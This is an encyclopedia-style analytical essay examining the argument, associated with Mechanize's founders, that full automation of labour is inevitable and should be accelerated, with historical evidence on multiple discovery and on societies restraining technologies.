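# The argument that full automation of work is inevitable and should be hastened

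## The argument and the people who make it

Full automation means that machines can do every paid job without human help. Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe it is inevitable, whatever anyone chooses. They conclude that, since nobody can prevent it, a person or company that hastens it does little harm and brings its benefits sooner. Engineers who accept this reasoning can use it to answer the objection that their work will take away other people's livelihoods.

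The best-known statement of the argument is *The future of AI is already written*, an essay that Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil published on 6 October 2025. The three had founded Mechanize, a company that sells AI laboratories the means of training models to do people's jobs. Their commercial interest in the conclusion is a reason to check the premises carefully, but not to reject them.

### Mechanize and what it sells

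Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil announced Mechanize on 17 April 2025. All three came from Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies and forecasts AI progress, which Besiroglu co-founded in 2022. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Barnett had already left Epoch and that the other two planned to stay for another month or so. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) promised in the founding announcement to produce training material that would "enable the full automation of the economy". They estimated the size of the market from total wages, which were around $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide. They bet that most of AI's value would come from ordinary labour rather than from "geniuses in a data center", the picture of AI as a mass of brilliant researchers that others in the industry preferred.

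Mechanize's backers included Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The copy of the original announcement in *You Better Mechanize*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also lists Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Google has since hired Besiroglu and reportedly more than ten of Mechanize's engineers, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

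The founders stood out partly for their candour. Technology executives have usually described their products as augmentation, meaning AI that makes workers more productive but leaves them in their jobs. *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), a New York Times profile of the three published in The Star, says its reporter had heard that description for years and considered it a lie. Mechanize's founders stated in their first press release that they aimed to replace workers.

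Mechanize sells reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic grading. It does not train models itself, but sells the environments to the leading laboratories, which use them to train theirs. As Mechanize describes the process, a model enters a simulated workplace and receives an objective, such as building a design feature, reorganising a body of code or finding the fault in an application. The environment grades the model's attempt, and the training procedure uses the grade as a reward, adjusting the model so that the moves that led to high scores become more likely in later attempts.

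Laboratories buy environments because good ones are slow to make and a model needs a great many of them. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) complained that laboratories were training models on narrow tasks in highly specialised settings, and that the resulting skills broke down elsewhere. They proposed much more training on much more varied material, an approach that had worked for text with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Each new environment needs a realistic setting and a grader that the model cannot easily fool, and for work such as software engineering, building these takes skilled people. Barber and Denain, in Epoch AI's newsletter, called such environments central to how leading laboratories train, and cited a press report of September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them within a year.

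Mechanize began with software engineering. Besiroglu told reporters that the immediate target was white-collar work, since manual work would need robots, but the company's long-term goal is to automate "all valuable work in the economy".

The launch angered many people who had thought of Epoch AI as an ally in making AI safe. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu "a traitor", and one commenter thought the news all but confirmed that Epoch's research had been contributing to the development of more powerful models. Among the replies that thezvi collected, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, saw the company as one more entrant in a race that would leave most people worse off. Tao Lin, who had talked with the founders over several years, did not feel betrayed, because they had never seemed to him to oppose faster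 AI. A few readers welcomed the plan as a move towards practical, specialised tools. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that long tasks without clear criteria for success were about the least specialised product he had ever heard a company pitch. The founders later answered the gravest charge, that their work could end in human extinction, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025).

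Much of this quarrel stemmed from different forecasts. In a podcast with Patel at the time of the launch, Besiroglu and Erdil said they did not expect an AI able to do everything a remote worker does until 2040 to 2045. Somebody who thinks that transition is decades off and expects the risks to be manageable will see a company like Mechanize as a way to spread useful tools. thezvi disagreed with most of what they said but granted that founding the company followed from their beliefs.

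### The essay of October 2025

Barnett and colleagues begin with a choice that AI companies seem to face between building agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own and take over entire jobs, and building tools that help people do those jobs. They call this a false choice. They argue that somebody is certain to build agents that replace labour, because these will prove so much more useful than tools. In their view, the only open question is whether to hasten the change or "wait for others to initiate it in our absence".

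They think humanity is better compared to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley" than to the usual ship's captain, who picks a destination and steers round the storms. In their view, people may put barriers in the water by banning some technologies and pushing others, but physical constraints and economic incentives act like gravity, and the stream will still reach the valley floor. The comparison assumes there is only one valley, but water that falls near a watershed can run down either side, and a small ridge determines which side it takes.

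The body of the essay has four parts. The first concerns what the founders call the tech tree, in which each invention depends on earlier ones. They support it with multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same invention at about the same time, and with the similarities between societies that had no contact, such as Aztec Mexico and Spain. The second part considers technologies that societies seem to have refused. They argue that the United States could hold back nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job for nearly the same price, whereas states kept building nuclear weapons because those had no such substitute. They set aside human cloning as too recent and too slow to bring benefits to prove much.

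In the third part they apply this to AI. They argue that a machine can in principle perform any task, so a country that rejects AI will fall far behind the others, and that an AI that needs no human helper will in the long run outcompete one that does. In the last part they say people should welcome the result because it will bring material abundance, medical cures that extend billions of lives, and eventually the ability to eliminate chronic pain and change one's own moods.

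This last part is very short given how much the argument depends on it. keller, who shares some of the founders' assumptions about technology, dismissed it in a reply, *Water Above the Ocean*, as "a paragraph and a half of possibilities". The founders have said more elsewhere, and Barnett in particular has argued that automation would save lives by bringing cures sooner. But the essay gives far less support to the claim that full automation is good than to the claim that it is coming. Its closing line is a job advertisement that asks software engineers whether they want to "help accelerate the inevitable".

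### The argument in five steps

Barnett and colleagues do not number their premises. Their reasoning comes apart into five steps and a conclusion:

1. Physics and economic incentives fix the order in which technologies arrive.
2. When a technology gives quick, overwhelming advantages to those who adopt it, attempts to forgo it fail.
3. Full automation is such a technology, and it beats augmentation.
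4. So anyone's choice affects only when full automation comes.
5. Full automation is good on balance.

Therefore hastening full automation does little harm and much good.

A fixed order (step 1) does not by itself make anything happen, and many societies stayed at one level of technology for centuries. Competition (step 2) drives development. The founders limit that step to advantages that are both large and fast, which lets them exclude cloning.

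Step 3 assumes more than it first seems to, because full automation must offer much more than augmentation for the money, and must continue to. The founders explain the retreat from nuclear power by saying that substitutes worked about as well for about as much money. By the same reasoning, if augmentation delivered most of the gains of full automation at a similar cost, a society could forgo full automation quite easily. Besiroglu confused the point at the launch when he said that human wages would rise because people become "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform", since no such roles exist under full automation. Erdil's version on Patel's podcast fits the essay better. In it, wages rise at first and later fall, and people then live on what they own.

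The inference in step 4 has two gaps. First, the earlier steps are about what humanity or rival nations can refuse, while step 4 is about any single person or firm. One firm's work may substantially affect how fast automation happens even if no nation could stop it. Second, the earlier steps don't support the word "only". If nobody can prevent an outcome, any effect people's choices have must be on something other than whether it happens. Those choices may affect when it happens, but the first three steps don't rule out that they also affect how safe the machines are or who owns them.

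In step 5 the founders go from arguing that full automation is worth having to arguing that it should come sooner. The upside, they write, "will likely far exceed the costs, making it desirable to accelerate". But surgery may be worth having and still go better after a week of preparation. Their conclusion also requires that extra time would not improve the outcome by much, or that the harm from waiting would outweigh the improvement. They had sounded less sure on the podcast in April. According to thezvi's account, they did not know whether faster AI made good outcomes more or less likely, and they relied on the interests of people alive today, some of whom die in every year of delay.

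If full automation is inevitable and a company can change only the date it arrives, the company can take credit or blame only for the effects of the earlier date. Someone who thought full automation excellent but far from certain would therefore have a stronger reason to work on it than someone who thought it was coming anyway.

### Four meanings of "inevitable"

Most of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "inevitable". A person who calls full automation inevitable may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

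| The claim concerns | Meaning | Wording in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Whether | Full automation will happen at some time | "Full automation is inevitable" |
| When | It will happen by a certain date, or soon after it becomes possible | prior discoveries constrain "what we can develop, and when" |
| In what order | It will come after certain inventions and before others, whatever people prefer | "in roughly the same order" |
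| In what form | The machines, their owners and the rules for their use will be much the same whatever people choose | "in roughly the same way" |

The founders switch between these claims within a few lines. They first state that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "in roughly the same order" regardless of its choices, which is a claim about whether technologies will arrive, in what order and in what form. In the next paragraph they concede that people can put up barriers, but say these "will only delay the inevitable", which still claims that the technologies will arrive but leaves the date open.

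The two statements are harder to reconcile than they appear. A barrier seldom slows all technologies equally. If governments held back autonomous agents for twenty years while work on medicine and on methods for controlling AI went ahead, agents would arrive after inventions they would otherwise have preceded. The word "roughly" allows for small shifts in the order, so the founders are consistent as long as delays are short compared with the gaps between inventions, but they never argue that delays must be short. Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, challenges this point in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay. He maintains that differential technological development, which means speeding up protective or helpful technologies relative to dangerous ones, is achievable. He can grant that full automation is coming and still deny that the order is settled.

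They make a similar concession about form. Near the end of the historical part, they write that "Delaying or regulating its use may be possible" for a powerful technology, but that forgoing it entirely is not. Regulating how a technology is used means regulating its form, and form is what matters to most people, such as whether they keep an income or a vote that counts.

The argument works only if the date of full automation is open, since nobody can hasten an event whose date is fixed. Yet some of the founders' own evidence suggests that it isn't very open. They say that technologies routinely emerge soon after they become possible. Their example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, about two years after enough computing power existed. If the lag is usually that short, a company can hasten very little unless it also hastens the prerequisites. Mechanize might claim to do that, because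 environments are one of the prerequisites.

"Only delay" is a significant concession, because a delay could last a year or a century, and a century's delay is the same as never to a person now aged fifty. The founders plainly think dates matter a great deal, since they want to hurry.

They also treat a probable outcome as certain. AI that fully replaces labour, they write, "will likely be far more competitive, making their creation inevitable". A likely premise supports only a likely conclusion. That weaker claim is still serious, and a government that put the chance of full automation at 80 per cent would have good reason to plan for it. But this would leave a 20 per cent chance that choices decide the matter, so full automation would not be inevitable.

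Critics attack different claims. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) rejects the plainest one, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will certainly arrive. He calls this belief widespread and false. Drago focuses on a claim about order. Refuting one of these claims may not refute the other.

### Others who hold a version of it

The idea is much older than the AI industry. Borretti finds it in the English novelist Samuel Butler, who observed in 1863 that machines were improving faster than people. Butler expected machines to become the masters, but his conclusion was the opposite of Mechanize's. He argued that people should destroy the machines at once, and that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

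Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, defended something close to step 1, the fixed order of technologies, fifteen years before the Mechanize essay. In *What Technology Wants* (2010) he argued that inventions follow a largely set sequence and that bans only postpone them. In *The Inevitable* (2016) he was more careful than the founders to distinguish a technology from its particular form, writing that the telephone was inevitable but the iPhone was not. He disagrees with them about step 3. His Wired article *Better Than Human* (2012) predicted that machines would take over most existing jobs and that people would keep inventing new ones. If he is right, work is never quite fully automated, because new jobs keep appearing. He advises accepting the general direction and working on the details.

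Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, formed online in 2022 around a group of mostly pseudonymous writers. One of them, who posted as Beff Jezos, later turned out to be the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In their founding posts, they argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself into forms that capture and use more energy, that life, markets and intelligence are such forms, and that people who resist their growth are wasting their effort. The movement's members thus accept that resistance fails (step 2) and that the outcome is good (step 5), for reasons unrelated to labour costs. They also campaign hard against AI regulation, which makes sense only if regulation could slow AI down.

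Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who listed two e/acc writers among his heroes, supports a similar policy but accepts almost none of the argument's premises. He argues for hastening AI because of its benefits, without relying on inevitability. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, a kind of reason the founders also give for speed. But he rejects step 3 because he expects AI to augment workers and raise their wages without limit. He also insists that people are and will remain the masters of technology.

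Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further than the founders. In his talk *AI Succession* (2023), he said that AI will eventually succeed humanity as the leading power on Earth and that people should prepare for this without fear. Interviewed by Patel in September 2025, he gave four reasons: no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity; researchers will work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent beings gain resources and power. In his argument, the lack of a common authority fills the role of competition in step 2, and the expectation that AI will surpass human ability largely fills the role of step 3. He does not rely on a tech tree. He is more guarded than the founders about step 5, because he allowed that succession could turn out well or less well, which leaves room for choices about its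 form.

### The older debate on technological determinism

Step 1 draws on technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a course set by physics and incentives, and shapes society more than society shapes it. The economist Robert Heilbroner carefully defended the view in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), dividing it into two questions: whether technology follows a fixed sequence, and whether a given technology imposes a given kind of society. He supported the idea of a fixed sequence by citing the frequency of simultaneous invention, the rarity of leaps far ahead of existing technique, and the predictability of technical progress. He also confined the view to a particular period. He thought technology drives history most strongly when markets have freed technical change and the institutions that might guide it are still weak. Many later scholars of technology rejected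 determinism and studied how firms, users and states had shaped particular machines. keller, who thinks determinism is obviously correct, remarks that the word is now "a term of abuse" in those scholars' circles. The political scientist Allan Dafoe reopened the question in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He found determinism least convincing for single designs over short periods, and most convincing for whole societies over long ones, where military and economic rivalry eliminates groups that reject a powerful technology. The founders rely on this mechanism in step 2, but in Dafoe's version it is only as strong as the rivalry, so an agreement that eased the rivalry would give societies back some of their choice.

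## Do inventions arrive whatever people choose?

Barnett and colleagues defend step 1, the fixed order of technologies, by arguing that the tech tree "is discovered, not forged". Their evidence is a series of inventions that appeared in more than one place. Most of it is sound, and it is good evidence that these inventions didn't depend on any particular inventor. It is much weaker evidence that a society with different goals would have invented the same things, because most of the rival inventors had the same goal at the same time.

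### Inventions made more than once

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by passing an electric current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Smelters still use this method. In Germany Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, a month before Frank Whittle ran his in Britain. On 14 February 1876 the lawyers of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones at the US patent office, which logged Bell's fifth that day and Gray's thirty-ninth.

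The telephone is even stronger evidence for the founders' argument than they suggest. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley (2011), a Stanford law professor, points out that Philipp Reis had developed a transmitter by 1860, that Thomas Edison was also experimenting with a varying current, and that Bell had not yet got his telephone to work when he filed for a patent. Lemley also quotes Robert Noyce, who invented the integrated circuit within months of Jack Kilby and had no doubt that without his company "it would have arisen elsewhere in the very near future".

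The founders also rely on the two-year gap before GPT-4, which they date from Nvidia's revenue. But that gap shows little about how the earlier steps came about. Drago notes that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy would have been more profitable, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. Rivals might have done the same things a few years later, but the two-year gap cannot show whether they would have, because it begins after those decisions.

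### How common multiple discovery is

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas's classic paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. The list, drawn from histories of science and engineering, includes calculus, photography and sunspots, which four astronomers reported at about the same time. Because Ogburn and Thomas were looking for such cases, their list cannot show what share of all inventions were made independently more than once.

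The sociologist Robert Merton, whom the founders quote, went further in 1961. In a passage reproduced in the blog article *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he called discoveries made only once "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" and held that all discoveries are "in principle multiples". Many of Henry Cavendish's findings, for example, were still unknown when he died, and other scientists made them again. Merton reasoned that when a discovery is credited to one person, others were often close to making it and stopped when they heard the news. That must be true of many discoveries, but it makes his claim hard to test, because anyone can say that a discovery made only once would have been made again if news of it hadn't stopped the others.

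Lemley retells the histories of about fifteen famous inventions, from the steam engine to polypropylene, and finds that each had close rivals or forerunners. He concludes that almost all significant technologies have near-simultaneous inventors. His evidence does not support so broad a claim. He relies partly on Ogburn and Thomas's list, from which no one can calculate what proportion of inventions had near-simultaneous inventors, and several of his cases show people building on one another's work. The Wright brothers asked the Smithsonian Institution in 1899 for all available information on flight. The rival claimants to the laser patent had worked together at Columbia University, and Lemley grants that this was not true independent invention.

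Later researchers have tried to count multiples as a share of all the work in a field, and they find far fewer. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews their counts. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, someone else gets the result first in about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein model in one database, Hill and Stein found independent discovery for 2.9% of proteins. The rate was about 0.02% for American patents, judging by the disputes over who invented first that the patent office decided between 1998 and 2014.

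Important work is duplicated much more often than unimportant work, which these averages obscure. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular cluster of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Researchers tend to choose the same problems when they can see the value beforehand, and Clancy concludes that there is plenty of built-in redundancy in the core of human knowledge but little in its finer details. This supports the founders' argument, since few goals in technology are more obviously valuable than a machine that does paid work.

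### The odds that somebody else would have done it

A simple model uses such rates to estimate the chance that a discovery would have been made without its discoverer. The model assumes that very many people work independently and that each has a small chance of making the discovery. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution. If *m* is the average number of successes, the chance of exactly *k* successes is m^k e^(−m) / k!, and the chance of none is e^(−m). Removing one person from a large crowd barely changes *m*, so once somebody has made the discovery, e^(−m) is also the chance that nobody else would have.

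| Average number of discoverers (*m*) | Chance that nobody else would have made a given person's discovery | Share of completed discoveries with only one discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 77% |
| 1 | 37% | 58% |
| 2 | 14% | 31% |
| 3 | 5% | 16% |

The last column is higher because it counts discoveries instead of people, so a discovery made by three people counts once. Merton believed that multiples outnumber singletons, which by this arithmetic requires *m* to be above about 1.26.

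The historian of science Derek de Solla Price tried the model on Merton's figures in 1963. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree, so that *m* is 1. On average, two men will grab the same apple in 184 cases, three men in 61 and four in 15. Merton had counted 179 discoveries with two discoverers, 51 with three and 17 with four. The match is close, but the model also leaves 368 apples unpicked. If it also holds for the discoveries that nobody listed, more than a third of the discoveries within reach were not made.

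The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who worked on such models for decades, concluded that chance is the primary cause of discovery, and that genius, logic and the spirit of the age only enhance or constrain it. This counts against the founders' argument. He reasoned that if ripe discoveries were bound to happen, most of them should have several discoverers. The lists instead contain many pairs, fewer triples and very few larger groups, which is the pattern to expect when each attempt has a low chance of success.

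The calculation assumes independence, which is often false. Rival teams share funders, teachers and suppliers, and they may all stop together when a government cancels a programme or a theory falls out of favour. The calculation also assumes that demand for the discovery stays fixed. Although the formula makes any one inventor look dispensable, its result depends heavily on how many people are trying. If a society loses interest and half the researchers leave, an *m* of 3 falls to 1.5, and the chance that nobody makes the discovery rises from 5% to 22%. If nine in ten leave, it rises to 74%.

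The odds also depend on how long we wait. Clancy calculates that if someone else has a 2 to 3% chance each year of discovering an abandoned idea, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years is 54 to 67%. For an important idea with a 10% chance each year, it is only 12%. Over a century, even a 2% annual chance leaves just 13% of ideas undiscovered, provided that people stay interested throughout. Most inventions may therefore arrive eventually, as determinists claim, but much later than they expect.

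### What a shared goal explains

Merton (1963) stated a condition that the founders leave out. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and when enough investigators turn to the problem, drawn by social needs or by developments within science. He added that nobody knew how many were enough. He warned that if research funders tried to avoid "wasteful duplication" by paying only one team or very few to work on a problem, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval".

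Multiple discovery shows that individual inventors are replaceable when many people pursue the same goal. The founders' claim that choices make no difference to which technologies arrive also requires that a society with other goals would end up with the same inventions, and multiple discovery doesn't settle that. Merton thought a scientific genius did the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, so losing a genius could delay discoveries a good deal even if others eventually made them.

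Lemley's explanation of why inventions coincide supports this reading. Consumers start to want something, or an input such as a battery suddenly becomes cheaper, and many people respond at once because they have access to the same knowledge. Hall and Héroult worked an ocean apart, but they belonged to the same industrial civilisation, knew the same chemistry and had similar customers, so comparing them cannot show what a society with other priorities would have done.

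When few people are pursuing an invention, there may be nobody else to make it if its inventor doesn't. Lemley finds that most inventions without a rival began as accidents. Alexander Fleming discovered the effect of penicillin when mould contaminated his bacteria, and Charles Goodyear found out how to vulcanise rubber after a batch sat on a hot stove. Chester Carlson invented the photocopier deliberately, but he used static electricity while the big corporate laboratories pursued light-sensitive chemicals, and nobody else developed anything similar for decades.

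### Separate civilisations

Societies that had no contact are a better test, because they shared neither knowledge nor markets. The founders point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed apart for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation and terraced fields, street grids, a concept of zero, dyed cotton, currency, hereditary nobles and officials who collected taxes. The founders infer that societies often face problems with only one efficient solution. Critics reply that the founders selected the similarities and left out the differences. Spain had ships that could cross an ocean, and the two societies differed greatly in their capacity for organised violence.

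The founders compare this convergence with the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as octopuses, which evolved separately but both have a cornea, lens, iris and retina. Drago objects that people have two eyes and spiders have eight. This is a poor counterexample, because each of a spider's eyes also focuses light through a single lens onto a retina. Insects would be a better one, because they have flourished for hundreds of millions of years with compound eyes that work quite differently.

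The comparison with the Aztecs is also of limited use for predicting AI, because it covers only pre-industrial societies. Farming arose independently in many places, but ACOUP's *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* (2022) argues that the industrial revolution happened largely in one place, once, and spread from there because the world of the 1700s was so well connected. The post allows that it might have happened with other technologies and resources, though its author has yet to see a plausible alternative. Modern computing descends from that single case, so nobody can compare two independent industrial histories as the founders compare Aztec and Spanish irrigation.

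#### Wheels, concrete and type

The founders list the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed independently. Drago replies that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels, although the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draught animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas carried goods on llamas but used no wheels either.

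The toys suggest that people invented the wheel a second time, as the founders would expect. But full automation requires people to use machines as well as invent them, and here people used the wheel only in toys for centuries. Perhaps carts were not worth making where forced labourers already carried the loads. If so, incentives did decide whether the wheel was put to work, but those incentives came partly from how that particular society organised work.

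Societies can also lose what they have invented. By Drago's account, builders took nearly two thousand years to recover the recipe for Roman concrete. Greek craftsmen built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Neither case proves that a society chose a different path. Builders managed with other materials, and modern concrete does most of the same jobs. A determinist can therefore fairly say that the function came back in another form, although the gap lasted more than fifty generations.

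Printers in China had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, and Lemley mentions others in Europe who worked on it independently. But type transformed European publishing long before it could do the same in China, because a Chinese printer needed thousands of characters and a European printer only a few dozen letters. Chinese printers also had a good substitute in carved wooden blocks. Someone who knew only that China had movable type would have wrongly predicted a European-style printing revolution there. The case supports the founders on whether an invention will arise but counts against them on how it will be used.

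### Late adoption, and inventions nobody made

Determinists reply that adoption in these cases was only delayed. Mexico City now has plenty of cars, and engineers have worked out how the Romans made concrete. Drago calls this reply unfalsifiable, since no delay, however long, could count against it. He also distinguishes diffusion from invention. Mexico got its carts from Spanish conquerors and did not develop them itself. The founders could answer that conquest is how societies that forgo a useful technology lose to their rivals. This is a good answer, but it relies on rivalry (step 2), not on a fixed order of invention (step 1). Drago also gives rivalry some weight when he says that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state because they lacked the competition that produced states elsewhere.

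A list of multiples is also weak evidence because it leaves out inventions that people could have made but never did. Some inventions do come promptly, as the founders say. The telegraph followed very soon after the theory of electromagnetism, according to The Roots of Progress' *why did it take so long*, a collection of writing on "ideas behind their time". But many other inventions seem to have come far later than they could have. The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* gives the bicycle, the cotton gin and the threshing machine as examples. It argues that an invention will not happen unless it is technically possible and has a market. Physics may settle what is possible, but laws, incomes and tastes help to make a market.

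These late inventions were at least made eventually. Historians cannot list the possible inventions that nobody has made yet, which correspond to the 368 apples left on Price's tree. The founders' claim that technologies "routinely emerge soon after they become possible" therefore rests on a record that omits the strongest evidence against it.

### Whether histories converge or diverge

One critic of the essay argues that a few rare events and people have outsized effects, so small differences can send history down very different paths. On 26 September 1983 Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis another Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, cast the only vote against firing a nuclear torpedo. The critic adds that delays and obstacles multiply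 across the many branches of the tech tree, so histories diverge.

A colleague of the critic replied that technologies serve lasting human needs and that humanity ends up with whatever serves those needs best. On this view, accidents of history affect only how long that takes. Cornelis Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, long before anyone had the propulsion or air supply to make one useful in war. Digital typesetting has now removed the obstacle that thousands of characters posed to Chinese printers. The colleague accepts that automation is inevitable unless a catastrophe destroys civilisation, but says people can still decide who owns the machines and who benefits.

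The Petrov and Arkhipov cases are strong evidence against the idea that anything is bound to happen whatever people do, since a nuclear war could have ended most research. They are weaker evidence against a fixed order of inventions, because any surviving society would still need to generate electricity before it had electric light. The critic also gives no reason to think that small differences grow, and markets and rival states might correct a detour as easily as enlarge it. The colleague assumes that each purpose has one best solution and that societies will find it.

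Clancy describes two conflicts that came close to an experiment on this question. After war broke out in 1914, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year until the fighting ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans barely touched. When the barriers fell, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and found that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems. In both conflicts, the two sides started with much the same knowledge and drifted towards different problems. Yet the opening of Soviet mathematics had no clear effect on how much mathematics people published or how often others cited it. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have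 crossed the Iron Curtain, or arisen on both sides of it.

AI that replaces labour is probably one of the most important ideas, which are the ones discovered more than once. Several well-funded laboratories can see its value in advance and are pursuing it at once, so *m* is high and probably none of their engineers is indispensable. But *m* is high because investors, governments and engineers want such AI now. Multiple discovery gives no reason to think they would keep funding it if voters turned against it or rival governments agreed to restrict it. The founders need separate evidence that societies cannot hold back a technology this useful.

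## Have societies held back powerful technologies?

According to step 2 of the argument, attempts to forgo a technology fail when it gives quick, overwhelming advantages to those who adopt it. Societies have held back more valuable technologies than the founders mention, some for decades. But most of these technologies had a reasonable substitute, or had benefits that came slowly or went to somebody else. Nuclear weapons and the deliberate cooling of the climate are harder for the founders to explain.

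### The substitute rule

Barnett and colleagues argue that restraint sometimes works because a society can easily constrain a technology with substitutes "that work about as well for nearly as cheap". Nuclear power has such substitutes, unlike nuclear weapons.

The founders treat the price of a substitute as a fact that societies have to accept, but restraint helped make nuclear power expensive relative to its substitutes. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of three case studies by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, reports that safety oversight raised the cost of building American plants tenfold. Before about 1970, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. Public opposition and regulation then reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Coal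 and gas would have looked like worse substitutes if that learning had continued.

Governments can also improve a substitute on purpose. Drago points out that they subsidised wind and solar power for years before either could compete with fossil fuels on cost. Both now can, and renewables supply about a third of the world's electricity. The founders' rule may be correct at any given moment, but a society that wants to avoid a technology can change how the rule applies by paying to improve a substitute.

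### Printing, machinery and encryption

The founders give three more examples of failed control. In each, the government wanted the technology for its own use and tried to decide who else could have it. These cases are good evidence about how technologies spread despite controls, but they don't test whether a society can forgo a technology it doesn't want.

The founders say Catholic monarchs tried to limit printing through licences and censorship but failed to curtail the growth of Protestantism. Francis I of France banned all printing in January 1535, after Protestants put up placards attacking the Mass, but he backed down within weeks. However, the growth of Protestantism is a poor measure of whether censorship worked, because Protestants remained very few in Spain and Italy, where inquisitors and censors were most active. Most rulers also wanted to keep presses, which they used to print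 their decrees.

The Ottoman Empire is a better test. Ibrahim Müteferrika opened the first press for books in Ottoman Turkish in the 1720s, about 270 years after Gutenberg's. Historians dispute whether sultans had ever banned such printing or readers were content with the work of the empire's many skilled scribes. If scribes were the reason, the case fits the substitute rule. Either way, the case shows that a great power in constant rivalry with its neighbours could go without an important technology for more than two centuries.

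Britain's ban on exporting machinery began earlier than the founders say. Parliament passed the main laws on textile machines in the 1770s and 1780s, relaxed them in the 1820s and repealed the last of them in 1843. The laws often failed to keep designs in Britain. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, memorized the design of Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery, sailed for the United States in 1789 and had the machinery running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Arkwright had patented his machine in 1769, so the Americans were about twenty years behind.

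China kept the secret of silk for far longer. Merchants were carrying Chinese silk westward by about 100 BC, but nobody in the Mediterranean world could produce it from silkworms until around AD 552, when monks reportedly smuggled eggs to Constantinople. The secret had reached Korea and Japan earlier, but it took more than six centuries to reach some of the richest customers, who had every reason to want it. It was harder to smuggle than Slater's knowledge because it required living eggs and the skill to rear them, not just a good memory. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026) concludes from nuclear, space, defence and computing cases that denying others a technology works only when several conditions coincide, which they rarely do.

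Encryption is the founders' best example of a technology that spread despite controls. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and in 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let the government decode private calls. The founders write that the government prosecuted developers, but in the best-known case, prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann, who had released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The founders also write that the controls collapsed within five years. That is true of the Clipper chip, but the export rules lasted until 2000, and for most of the decade American companies shipped deliberately weakened software abroad. Still, anyone with an internet connection could copy the strong version, and no government found a way to prevent it.

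### Nuclear and biological weapons

The founders call nuclear weapons the true test of whether humanity can control technology. If the test was whether anyone would build them, humanity failed it in 1945. In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The plan failed, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that researchers now mostly treat that failure as a warning.

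The record is much better on limiting how many countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have them in the 1970s, but nine have them now. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and finds that they abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had all sent the Soviet weapons on their soil to Russia by 1996. The world's stockpile has also fallen, from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000.

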